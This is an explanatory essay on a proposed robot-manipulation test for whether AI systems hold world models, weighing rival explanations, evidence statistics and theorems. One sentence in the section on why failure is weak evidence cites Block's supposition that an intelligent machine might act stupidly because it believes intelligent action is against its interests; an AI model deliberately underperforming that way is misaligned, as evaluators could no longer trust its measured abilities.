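# Would success on new robotic manipulation tasks show that an AI system has a model of the physical world?

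## The proposed test and the claim made for it

Robotic manipulation is the use of a mechanical arm to grasp, move and arrange objects. Factory arms mostly repeat motions that an engineer has programmed, but in much current research an AI system chooses the motions itself, using camera images and a written instruction. A world model, broadly defined, is information inside the system about its environment, such as where a cup is or what will happen if the arm pushes it. A system with a good world model can in principle work out what to do in situations its training didn't cover. Researchers usually can't tell whether a system has a world model simply by inspecting it, but success on unfamiliar tasks is one kind of indirect evidence.

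Bruce G's *A Proposed Test to Determine the Extent to Which Large Language Models*, posted on 24 February 2023 on LessWrong, a public forum for essays on reasoning and AI, proposes a way to gather such evidence. The test would connect a large language model, or another AI system, to a robot arm to find out whether it could reach physical goals that require several steps and accurate reasoning about cause and effect. Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large bodies of text to continue a passage plausibly. Those of the time, including well-known examples such as GPT-3 and PaLM, wrote fluently but still made obvious errors, and Bruce G saw reason to doubt that they understood the words they generated or the world those words describe.

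### How the test runs

Several objects lie on a table, within reach of an arm that ends in a claw or mechanical hand. The arm can make only a limited range of small moves, which Bruce G calls primitive actions, such as "Go down to the table", "Move forward 6 inches" or "Close the claw to grip object". At the start, the AI system receives a written description of the goal, a description of the primitive actions with the text command for each, and a picture or video feed of the starting position.

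The system then outputs a text command for one move. The arm carries it out, and the next input contains a picture or video of the new positions. If the output isn't a valid command, the arm stays where it is and the next input contains an error message. The cycle repeats until the system outputs an "End Task" string, which is meant to signal that the goal has been reached. The run then stops and the researchers evaluate the result. They may also include a count of the moves so far, restate the instructions in each prompt, or provide a command for reviewing the transcript without moving the arm. Bruce G thought that this last function arguably belonged in the AI system's own memory.

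The post's example is a sorting task. Three blue cubes, three red cubes, three blue pyramids and three red pyramids are on a table with four buckets, whose numbers, 1 to 4, face the camera. The goal is to put the blue cubes into bucket 1, the red cubes into bucket 2, the blue pyramids into bucket 3 and the red pyramids into bucket 4. If the arm needs six commands to move one object (move over it, lower the claw, close it, raise it, move over the bucket, open it), it needs seventy-two to move all twelve, and the claw will fail to pick up a cube if it comes down slightly to one side. The written goal includes none of these steps, so the system has to work out from "blue cubes into bucket 1" which command suits the present positions of the claw and the cube.

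Researchers have since built interfaces very similar to this one. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, steers an arm with short commands to move, rotate, operate the gripper or declare the task done. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra new images after each completed move and an error message after each invalid one. The model's average success rate on simulated tasks was 22.48%.

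### New versions of the task and the comparison with people

Bruce G expected that a major developer could train a system on a single version of the task until it did very well on fresh instances of that version, with the same goal, class of objects and primitive actions. The same system might still fail on other versions. The informative trials are therefore on variants, meaning versions that differ from the trained ones in objects, layout, available moves, equipment or goal. The post suggests several changes:

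- different objects to manipulate;
- different starting positions;
- a different set of primitive actions, which the instructions may describe by a rule, as with a command "Rotate Claw X Degrees" that works only when X is a multiple of 5;
- two or more arms with different grippers, so that the system has to find out which arm can hold which object;
- objects out of view at the start, with commands that move the camera.

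These changes require quite different things of the system. New starting positions are hard to distinguish from new instances of the trained version, and training on enough layouts might prepare a system for them. With a new set of commands, the learned association between picture and command no longer works, so the system has to work out the physical effect of an unfamiliar command from the instructions and its observations. The strength of the test therefore depends on how much a variant differs from the training. Bruce G requires versions "very different" from the trained ones but doesn't say how to measure the difference.

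Bruce G also wanted each institution that runs the test to design its own version and keep the details private until the trial. Developers who knew the details could train for them, and the trial would again measure skill at a practised task.

The test compares the AI system's performance with that of people. Sorting cubes by hand is trivially easy for a person, but much of that ease comes from the dexterity of human hands and arms. So the people in the comparison must type the same text commands to the same arm, with the same primitive actions, and may not touch the objects. Researchers can then compare the time taken, the number of moves, and whether each participant completed the task or how close they came. The human trials also check that the arm is physically capable of the task and that the instructions make sense to people other than their author. If people still did much better than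 the AI system, Bruce G would attribute the gap to cognitive advantages, such as better spatial reasoning or more flexible planning. In 2023, Bruce G thought this was the more likely outcome in the near future.

### Policies and how systems acquire them

Any system that takes the test has a policy, a learned or hand-written rule that turns observations and a goal into actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of choosing action a given the history h of the system's observations and actions and the goal g. In the sorting task, h is the series of pictures and commands so far, g is the instruction about cubes and pyramids, and a is the next command. Having a policy does not show whether a system has a world model, since even a thermostat has a policy.

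A language model can serve as a policy even though nobody trained it to be one. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. When the input contains a goal, a list of commands and a picture in a form the model can process, the model's continuation can be a command to the arm. The training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, and Zhu thinks a network may pick up information about those consequences by learning to predict the text, but cautions that it can predict plausible sequences without learning accurately what an action will do.

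A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot motions. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for pretrained policies that a language model can supervise. Engineers usually train VLAs by behaviour cloning. People or existing controllers steer robots through many tasks, and training adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the motions in those demonstrations. Other policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and training makes those that earn reward more likely.

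Training is model-free when it includes no component built to predict the results of actions. The term describes only what the engineers built, so the network may or may not have learned a model of its own. Zhu notes that a policy often has to capture aspects of its environment implicitly to make effective decisions, even when its designers gave it no explicit model. The LessWrong test is therefore interesting for systems without a built-in world model, because their behaviour might reveal one they learned in training.

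### Two senses of "world model"

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and influential statement of the idea that thought depends on inner models. He hypothesized that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives and react to future situations before they arise.

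Craik drew the idea from machines. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea. But it combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at one place. Someone translates the outside process into gear positions, the mechanism moves to new positions, and someone translates those back into a prediction about the tide. An engineer who reasons about a bridge does something similar and learns whether it will bear a train without building it. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose "relation-structure" resembles that of the process it imitates, in the aspects under consideration. He expected every such model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it models.

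The term "world model" is now used more loosely. Zhu finds its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, contrasts an older sense, an explicit model of how the environment changes, with a newer, wider sense that includes internal representations in which no one can isolate a separate simulator.

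A robot arm's system can have two kinds of model, which differ in content. A state model is an internal representation of the current state, such as where each cube lies and whether the claw is holding anything. A predictive model is internal information about what will happen if the arm takes a given action in a given state, for example that closing the claw two inches to the left of a cube will leave the cube on the table. One common kind of predictive model, in Zhu's notation, has the form p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the history h and the action a. A system can have a state model without a predictive model. For example, a program that lists the coordinates of every object in a camera image represents the present state, but it need not predict the effect of a push. Craik's small-scale model is predictive because its purpose is to try out actions, and it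 also needs some representation of the present state to start from.

An identity in Zhu shows how a predictive model relates to a policy:

p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g)

The probability that the system takes action a and then receives observation o′ equals the policy's probability of taking a multiplied by the probability of o′ once a has happened. Researchers can train a network to model either factor or both. In the robot-arm test, the AI system outputs only commands. The researchers observe which actions it chooses, but o′ comes from the physical table, and nobody records what the system expected o′ to be.

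### Planning, with and without feedback

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their outcomes and comparing those outcomes with the goal. In the form Zhu describes, a system considers different sequences of several actions. For each sequence, it uses a predictive model to compute the final state and measures how far that state is from the goal. It selects the sequence that ends closest to the goal, takes only the first action, and plans again after it gets a new observation.

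A predictive model also helps with variants of a task. Oh points out that how an environment responds to actions is separate from what anyone wants done in it, so a system can keep its model of the dynamics when the goal changes. A policy that reinforcement learning has fitted to one task doesn't separate the two, and Oh says a new task may mean learning the policy again from scratch. The LessWrong test is intuitively appealing because a reusable predictive model would explain how a system copes with a new goal and new objects without new training.

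In closed-loop control, a system gets a new observation after each move, while in open-loop control it commits to the whole sequence of moves beforehand. One task in the study by Berman and colleagues was open-loop. The language model received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to issue every movement command for a four-legged robot in advance, with no camera. The LessWrong test is closed-loop, so if the claw stops short of a cube, the system can see this in the next picture and move the claw a little further. The system can still plan, as Zhu's version shows, but it can often succeed without planning nearly as far ahead as an open-loop task would require.

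### What the claim asserts

In Bruce G's test, an AI system attempts many versions of the task that are very different from its training, and the engineers who trained it do not know the details of those versions in advance. If the system reliably performs at least as well as typical people, Bruce G says, this will be evidence that it has a model of the physical world and understands how to use that model, together with a goal in text, to figure out a sequence of actions that accomplishes the goal. Bruce G later asks whether, and to what extent, language models have world models that match reality closely enough to get things done, even where the task requires output unlike the statistical patterns in their training data.

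Taken together, these passages make four assertions about the successful system:

1. It has a world model.
2. The model matches the real world.
3. The system uses the model when it chooses its moves.
4. It uses the model to plan, from a goal in text, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Each of these claims could be true while a later one is false. A network might encode the position of every object on the table but leave that information unused because its commands depend on some simpler cue. It might use a state model without planning, for instance by finding the nearest blue cube and then following a practised routine for approaching the nearest object. A model can also be accurate to different degrees and in some respects but not others. One that gives every object the same weight could be good enough to sort light cubes and pyramids without a mistake, but would fail if one of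 them were made of lead. Success on a set of variants can support a match between the model and the world only in the respects that those variants depend on, much as Craik's definition limits a model's likeness to the aspects under consideration.

Bruce G does not distinguish state models from predictive ones. The post's reference to figuring out a sequence of actions suggests a predictive model, because the objects' current positions do not by themselves determine where a sequence of moves will lead. Planning is also the most demanding of the four assertions, since a system that plans successfully in this sense must have and use a predictive model that is accurate in the respects that matter for the task. Evidence that would be enough to show a state model may therefore be weak evidence of planning. The post gives no criterion for deciding when information inside a network amounts to a model,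 though later studies of network internals have proposed formal ones.

### The limits that Bruce G set

The post describes success as "evidence", and Bruce G was similarly cautious about particular results. After a commenter tried a text-only puzzle of this kind on ChatGPT and GPT-4, Bruce G replied, in a comment collected in *All of Bruce G's Comments + Replies*, that GPT-4's output did not make clear whether or how the model was representing anything like a visual picture of the task. GPT-4 had come close but failed. A correct answer would also have been a list of coordinates and commands, so it would hardly have settled the question either. This is a reason to require reliable success across many versions, as the post does.

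The claim is also narrower than the phrase "model of the physical world" suggests. Bruce G imagines a system trained only on manipulation tasks, with text limited to instructions and descriptions of objects. Its world model might include only the tabletop, the items on it and the arm. It would not need to know that humans exist, or to plan against an opponent. Bruce G sees no need in principle for intelligence of human scope, as long as the objects are inanimate and stationary. In practice, Bruce G believed that robust success would take a system much closer to general intelligence than those of early 2023, and did not expect a system based on GPT-4 to achieve it. If an AI system reliably outperformed people on several new and complicated versions of the test within a few years, Bruce G would expect advanced AI to arrive sooner.

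Bruce G objects that an AI system might do worse than people on the test because it cannot extract enough detail from the images, even if it has an adequate model of how objects behave. Failing a visual task does not show that a blind person lacks a world model. The objection concerns how to interpret failure, since a system that succeeds with a camera has evidently obtained the information it needed from the images.

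To meet the objection, Bruce G describes a version for a team of two. One member, a person or an AI system, receives the instructions and the goal, and perhaps a description of the starting position, but cannot see the table. The partner, always a person, sees the table but does not know the goal or whether the other member is human. In each round, the member with the goal either moves the arm or asks a question from a limited list, such as "What is under the claw?" The partner answers the question or, after a move, describes the new positions. The list is limited so that the member with the goal cannot tell the partner what it is and leave the partner to solve the task. Having people also take the role of the member who cannot see provides a human baseline under the same handicap.

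The test is meant to check whether an AI system can form, from words alone, a picture of the table precise enough to reason about which actions will reach the goal. Bruce G concedes that good tasks for this are hard to devise. The questions must allow the unsighted member to learn enough, and the task must be too complicated to solve by simple pattern matching on the instructions and answers. Success would also show something different, because the partner's descriptions supply much of the present state that a system with a camera would have to work out for itself. The AI system has to keep track of that state between answers and predict how each move will change it. Berman and colleagues tried a simpler way to separate vision from the rest. They replaced the camera images with text descriptions from another AI model and compared each system's performance with images and with descriptions.

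## Other explanations of success and the weight of the evidence

Suppose an AI system sorts the cubes and pyramids, then handles new objects, a new set of commands and a second arm. These results would support Bruce G's claim only to the extent that a system without a suitable world model would probably have failed. At least four kinds of system might succeed without learning a world model and planning with it. They might store a response to every situation, blend their responses to similar training situations, correct each mistake when it shows up in the camera image, or rely on engineered parts that do the physical reasoning for the network. These systems fail on different variants of the task, so passing any one variant rules out some of these explanations but leaves others.

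### Stored responses

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses entirely by looking up its replies. Programmers first record every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are sensible. When a person types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a recorded conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because programmers thought of every clever reply it gives.

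Block extends the idea to a robot whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Such a robot can receive only finitely many series of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle record an action for each. A table of this kind for Bruce G's test would contain a command for every possible history of instructions, pictures and earlier moves. A robot using it would pass every variant its makers had included and no others, so it could succeed on one that seemed to require long planning and fail on a trivial one.

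The obvious objection is that the table would be far too large. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. This reply doesn't work for the robot arm, because Bruce G claims that success is evidence, and a machine that nobody could build is not a serious explanation of a real arm's success.

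Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, turned the objection about size into a calculation. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Shieber assumes that a machine has a general ability to converse if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The judge draws k conversations at random, and the machine passes if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of them. A machine without the general ability passes with probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 0.2% for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So a machine that passes would almost certainly respond sensibly in a large share of all possible conversations, including ones the judge never tried.

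The memory needed to store all those responses grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber takes 10^200 bits as a very generous limit on the information that the universe can hold. He finds that a memorizing machine of that size would run out of responses after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A later calculation, which Shieber summarizes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduces this to a few seconds.

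The sorting task has a similarly large space of starting positions. If each of the twelve objects can lie at any point on a 100-by-100 grid, there are roughly 10^48 layouts, or about 10^45 if swapping two identical objects makes no difference. No computer could store an entry for each. If a system succeeds on layouts drawn at random, researchers can rule out that it memorized every layout.

However, a much smaller table would do nearly as well. The next command usually depends on only a small part of the scene, such as the distance and direction from the claw to the nearest unsorted block. The same grid has about 40,000 such offsets. Even with separate entries for whether the claw is raised or lowered and open or closed, the table fits on a cheap computer, and it handles all 10^45 layouts by treating the blocks one at a time. Block anticipated something similar with a hybrid machine that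 combines a modest store of conversations with a bag of tricks. Shieber's argument rules out memorizing the whole space, but a compact routine can also cover that space without having to predict anything.

### Interpolation between similar cases

Interpolation means working out a response to a new case from responses that worked in similar cases. A network that has learned to reach for cubes 10 and 20 inches away may reach correctly for one at 15 inches, even though no demonstration included that distance.

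*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) argues that diffusion policies, a successful kind of robot policy, do something even simpler. A diffusion policy is a network that generates a short sequence of motions by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, guided by the camera image. The paper hypothesizes that the network in effect finds the training image closest to the current one, as measured in its internal coding of images, and recalls the motions that went with it. When shown pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy still produced a sequence of motions from its training data. The paper also tests an explicit lookup table of images and motions. With relatively small training sets, the table matched the diffusion policy's performance, using 0.34% of the computing time and 0.85% of the memory.

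The result from He shows that lookup can realistically explain success on a manipulation task, at least when the training set is small. It doesn't show that a network trained on millions of demonstrations works the same way, and a lookup table that large would lose much of its efficiency advantage.

A system that interpolates should pass variants with new starting positions, new colours, or objects of intermediate size, but fail where the closest training cases call for the wrong action. For example, if the instructions swap the meanings of "left" and "right", the images look the same as in training, but every sideways command that used to work now moves the robot in the wrong direction.

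The argument from size also applies here. If variants differ in ten features, each with ten possible values, there are ten billion combinations, and a million demonstrations cover at most 0.01% of them. Almost any combination researchers draw at random will be new, but it may still be easy. If a block's shape determines the grip and its colour determines the bucket, a network that has learned each rule separately can handle a red pyramid even if it has never seen one.

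The argument is much stronger where features interact. Suppose an object's weight determines which arm can carry it, each arm can reach only some of the buckets, and a full bucket has to be emptied before use. The right first move then depends on several facts together, and two scenes that look alike may need quite different moves. A system that still succeeds across a wide range of such cases must be computing something close to the consequences of its actions. Several theorems also show that sufficiently general competence implies a predictive model.

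### Correction by feedback

Bruce G's test is closed-loop, so it permits very simple control. If the block is to the left of the claw, the system moves the claw left, and it keeps adjusting until the two line up. It then lowers the claw and closes it, and starts again if the claw comes up empty. This rule does not estimate where a series of moves will lead, because the next picture shows the outcome.

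The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended designs of this sort in the essay "Intelligence without representation" (1991). His robots sensed their surroundings continually instead of planning from a detailed internal description. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, describes one of them, Allen, which had a layered control system. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and the one above made it explore distant places. Allen had no model of the world that it could use for goals, planning or search. Müller notes, however, that the states of its logic gates depended on the surroundings and could be said to represent them. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later paper in which Brooks accepts representations that are "partial models of the world" but rejects explicit representations of goals.

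A feedback controller for the sorting task would have a partial state model in this sense, since it has to register where the block is relative to the claw. It would pass variants with new positions, new sizes and slippery surfaces, and would probably recover if someone moved a block during the run. It might even pass a variant with unfamiliar commands, if it could try each command and watch the result. It would do badly in several other situations:

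- mistakes are permanent, as when a glass falls off the table (trap-tube experiments with animals use the same idea, since one wrong pull loses the food);
- the arm must first move away from the goal, for instance to clear a bottle that blocks the way to the bucket;
- the number of moves is too small for trial and error;
- the task is open-loop, with a camera that shows only the starting position.

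Most of the variants in Bruce G's post have none of these features. The arm can pick up a dropped cube again, and the post sets no limit on moves. Counting the moves could be informative, because a system that finishes in about seventy-two commands has done little trial and error.

### Physical reasoning outside the network

In many robot systems, a language model sends commands to software that engineers wrote. *CaP-X* (2026) tests language models that write programs to control robots, and compares different sets of commands. The high-level commands handle perception, geometric reasoning and control, so the model mainly has to put the steps in order. A command such as "grasp the blue cube" may locate the cube, calculate where the fingers should go and steer the arm around obstacles. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark's central finding, from tests of twelve frontier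 models, is that success falls sharply when researchers remove these human-designed abstractions.

Block describes a player, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The moves are excellent, but they are not evidence that Jones can play chess. Similarly, a language model that calls a good grasping program may pass variants with new layouts, new goals and any objects that the program can handle. The model will fail where the program fails, for example on a transparent cup that the vision software doesn't detect. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* argues more generally that a model that only recombines such commands cannot exceed their accuracy.

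Whether this is a counterexample to Bruce G's claim depends on what "AI system" includes. If the engineers' software contains a physics simulator and searches for a sequence of moves, the complete system has a world model and plans with it. But the engineers already knew about that model, and success reveals nothing about what the network learned. *CaP-X* recommends evaluating models mainly with low-level commands, and Bruce G's primitive actions largely follow this recommendation. Low-level commands reduce the contribution of engineered parts but not that of feedback. In the *CaP-X* tests, models with low-level commands and several rounds of feedback did better than models with high-level commands and a single attempt.

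### How much a pass should raise confidence

A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem uses it to update the odds on the hypothesis:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false)

Suppose a researcher gives Bruce G's claim about some system a probability of 0.3 before the test, or odds of 3 to 7. If the claim is true, the researcher expects the system to pass a given variant 60% of the time, since a blurred image or a slipping claw can make even a system with a good world model fail. Suppose also that the variant changes only the starting positions, and that the rival kinds of system would pass it 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. A pass raises the odds to 6 to 7, a probability of 0.46, so the claim is still more likely false than true.

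If the researcher instead chooses a variant that the rivals would pass only 2% of the time, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. A pass then changes the odds to 90 to 7, a probability of 0.93. A video of the successful run might look equally impressive in both cases, but it wouldn't show how often other systems would have succeeded. Researchers can estimate that rate by building the rivals. A lookup table like He's, made from the same training data, and a hand-written feedback controller would both be fairly easy to run on each variant.

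The ratio also depends on which part of the claim is in question. A system with no information about the blocks' positions would almost never fill the right buckets, so success on even an easy variant is strong evidence of some kind of state model. It is much weaker evidence of planning, because a feedback controller would often succeed too.

Passing several weak variants may be no stronger evidence than passing one. If one pass has a ratio of 2, five passes have a ratio of 2^5 = 32 and raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.93 only if the passes are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose the 30% figure for rivals reflects a 30% chance that a rival is a feedback controller, which passes every variant of this type, and a 70% chance that it is something that passes none. The probability that a rival passes all five is then still 30%. If systems that fit the claim divide in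 the same way, with 60% passing everything and 40% nothing, the ratio after five passes is still 2 and the probability is 0.46, the same as after one pass.

A single variant of another type would add much more evidence. The feedback controller is now the only rival explanation left. Suppose the researchers switch off the camera after the first picture. The controller might then succeed 5% of the time. A system that fits the claim might succeed 40% of the time, less often than before because small errors accumulate. A pass would be 8 times as likely from such a system as from the controller, and it would raise the claim's probability from 0.46 to 0.87.

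### Severe tests

These calculations depend on a list of rival explanations, which may be incomplete. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has developed an account of evidence that focuses on this danger. According to *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test was very likely to give a less favourable result if the hypothesis were false. A hypothesis that meets both conditions has passed a severe test.

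Mayo illustrates the problem by comparing the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the rival hypothesis that all swans are black. A single white swan refutes the rival, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the 90% hypothesis is infinite. But the white swan hardly tests the 90% hypothesis, because we might also see one if 30% or 60% of swans were white. Mayo calls it a fallacy to treat data as good evidence for a hypothesis merely because one alternative, out of many, fits them much worse.

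The same mistake is easy to make with a robot arm. Suppose a task needs seventy-two commands in the right order, with ten commands to choose from at each step. A system that chose at random would succeed about once in 10^72 attempts, so a success is overwhelming evidence against random choice. This calculation gives no reason to reject interpolation or feedback, because it doesn't estimate how likely a system using either would be to succeed.

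Mayo also objects that likelihood ratios ignore how the data were selected. If a system passes any one variant 10% of the time and its developers try twenty variants, there is an 88% chance that it will pass at least one, and they may publish only that pass. A ratio calculated from the published pass alone is the same whether the other nineteen attempts failed or never took place. Researchers who know the procedure can correct for this by calculating the probability of at least one pass in twenty under each hypothesis. With a 60% pass rate under the claim and 10% under its rivals, the ratio then falls from 6 to about 1.1. On either approach, researchers should choose the variants in advance and report every run.

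There is a deeper disagreement about what the result of a test should be. For Mayo, severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not the probability that the claim is true, so she would not use the figure of 0.3 in the example above. Her approach has some appeal here because nobody has a principled way to choose that figure, but it still requires thinking of rival explanations. "This system has a model of the physical world" can be false in so many ways that no single trial is likely to detect them all. A narrower claim, such as that the system predicts whether a tall block will topple when the arm pushes it near the top, is easier to test severely because the ways it could be false are easier to list.

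### Secrecy, novelty and reliability

A trial can meet any one of Bruce G's three conditions (secrecy, novelty and reliability) without meeting the others, so they are not a single demand for a hard test.

Secrecy prevents the engineers from training the system for the test. In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, Mayo (1996) uses the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center to explain why such precautions matter but are not always necessary. Nineteen callers claimed responsibility within a day, but they called after the first news reports, when anyone could have made the claim, and this greatly weakened their credibility. Yet within a week investigators had found the man who rented the truck by using evidence they already had, including an identification number on a piece of its chassis. Mayo concludes that novel evidence is valuable when it makes a test more severe, but that novelty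 is neither necessary nor sufficient for severity.

A task variant kept secret from the engineers can still be familiar to the system. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes "system-centric" generalization, to situations new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalization, to situations new to both the system and its developers. For example, a laboratory might secretly design a task in which the arm stacks cups, when the training data already include thousands of videos of people stacking cups. Conversely, a published variant may remain very unlike the training data if nobody trains on it.

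Keeping a test secret also limits who can be convinced by its results. Shieber compares a Turing test to an interactive proof, a computer science procedure in which one party convinces another by answering a series of unpredictable questions. Such a proof convinces only the person who chose the questions, because anyone else has to trust that the two parties did not arrange them beforehand. Bruce G's proposal that each institution design its own private version of the test therefore gives each institution good evidence but gives the public weaker evidence. Hidden robot evaluations have the same limitation.

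Judging how novel a task is requires a measure of its distance from the training data, and no obvious measure exists. *On the Measure of Intelligence* ranks generalization from "local", within a single task, through "broad", across a wide category of tasks, to "extreme", but these levels are not quantities. Similarity between images is a poor guide, because a patterned tablecloth changes most of the picture without changing the required moves. Similarity between instructions can also mislead, since swapping the meanings of "left" and "right" affects only two words but reverses every sideways move. A more useful measure would be how well the responses from training would work in the new case. Researchers could estimate this by checking whether a lookup table or a simple interpolating network, built from the same data, also succeeds.

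For large commercial models, outsiders usually can't compare test items with the training data because they can't see the data. In the Science News article *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Erik Arakelyan, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says there is no way to prove or disprove that a model was trained on a test item unless the company releases its training datasets. The article also describes a study reported in 2019, which found that questions in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of commonsense reasoning proposed in 2011, contained statistical associations that could lead a system to the right answers without that reasoning. An item that is absent from the training data can therefore still be easy for a system if it repeats a pattern the system has learned.

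Measuring how reliably a system succeeds takes many trials. If its failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30: if none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is 3/n. Thirty-six robot runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 8%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. The guide adds that "no events" means little unless someone looked carefully. Likewise, a record of no failures means little if researchers accept the system's "End Task" message without checking the buckets.

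The result applies only to the range of cases from which the researchers drew their trials. Thirty-six runs of one variant show how well the system performs on that variant. To measure its performance across a defined set of variants, the researchers could instead run it once on each of thirty-six variants chosen at random from the set. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024), which proposes testing understanding by performance alone, requires the tester to specify a scope of questions and a passing grade. Bruce G's phrase "many versions" specifies neither the scope nor the grade.

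A few trials can still be informative if rival explanations make success on the task variant unlikely. An article in Communications of the ACM criticizes a comparison of language models that used six examples, all chosen because GPT-3 had failed on them, so the comparison could detect improvement but not deterioration. The article calls six examples statistically unreliable, but allows that one correct answer to a complicated problem is an interesting success if the problem is definitely quite different from anything in the training set. Judged by likelihood ratios, a single pass that would occur 2% of the time under rival explanations is better evidence than any number of passes that a feedback controller would achieve every time.

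### Why failure is weaker evidence

In the example above, a system that fits the claim fails the variant 40% of the time, and systems that fit the rival explanations pass it 2% of the time. A failure therefore lowers the probability of the claim from 0.3 to 0.15, dividing the odds by about 2.5, while a pass raises it to 0.93, multiplying the odds by 30. A failure is weaker evidence because a system can fail for many reasons unrelated to its world model.

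One of these reasons is that, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes, the chances of failure compound over the many small actions in a long task. If each of the seventy-two commands in the sorting task works 99% of the time and the system can't correct mistakes, a perfect plan succeeds in only about 48.5% of runs. Block gives another reason when he distinguishes a capacity from a disposition. A paralysed person may be able to reason perfectly well but have no means of showing it, and an intelligent machine might act stupidly because its program leads it to believe that intelligent action is against its interests. Bruce G's comparison with a blind person is a similar case.

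The asymmetry, however, depends on how often rivals pass and how often a system with a world model fails. On the easy variant, which rivals pass 30% of the time, a pass doubles the odds and a failure reduces them by a factor of 1.75, so the two results have almost equal weight. A failure is also much stronger evidence against the claim if researchers can rule out causes other than the lack of a world model. Successful human trials already rule out an inadequate arm and unclear instructions. If further checks on the system's vision raised the expected pass rate for a system with a world model from 60% to 95%, a failure on the hard variant would lower the probability of the claim from 0.3 to about 0.02.

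How a system fails also matters. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's standard for understanding allows some wrong answers but not "ridiculous" ones, and the article in Communications of the ACM treats a mistake on a simple example as definite proof of a gap. If the claw comes down half an inch to one side of a cube, the system may only have estimated the distance poorly. But if it closes the claw in empty air, carries nothing to bucket 1 and then outputs "End Task", despite a clear picture showing the cube still on the table, it probably lacks an accurate state model or isn't using the one it has.

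## Theorems that derive a world model from general competence

A likelihood ratio depends on an estimate of how often systems without a world model would pass a test, but a mathematical proof could replace part of that estimate. If a proof establishes that every policy above a certain level of competence must reflect how the environment responds to actions, then any system that reaches that level has this information, whatever its architecture or training.

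An early attempt was the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps a system in some desired condition, as a thermostat does for a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that makes its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as the model, but a deterministic policy can take the same action in every state. Suppose the goal is to bring a ball to rest against the far edge of a tray. A controller that always tilts the tray forward will succeed every time, although it has no information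 about where the ball is or how it rolls.

Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, and that an outsider can work out those predictions from its choices. Brooks had hoped that intelligent behaviour could emerge without a world model, and the success of model-free robot policies seemed to support this.

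### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem concerns an environment with a list of possible states and a list of possible actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In a robot task, s might be "open claw around the cube", a might be "close the claw", and s′ might be "claw holding the cube". Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with limited error, which makes it a predictive model rather than a state model.

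The proof makes several assumptions:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions;
- the transition probabilities never change;
- some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other;
- the agent observes the complete state;
- the agent's policy is deterministic.

A simple goal is to reach a state or take an action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its sequence. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The better choice depends on how likely each course is to succeed, so a robot that usually chooses well must in some way reflect those probabilities.

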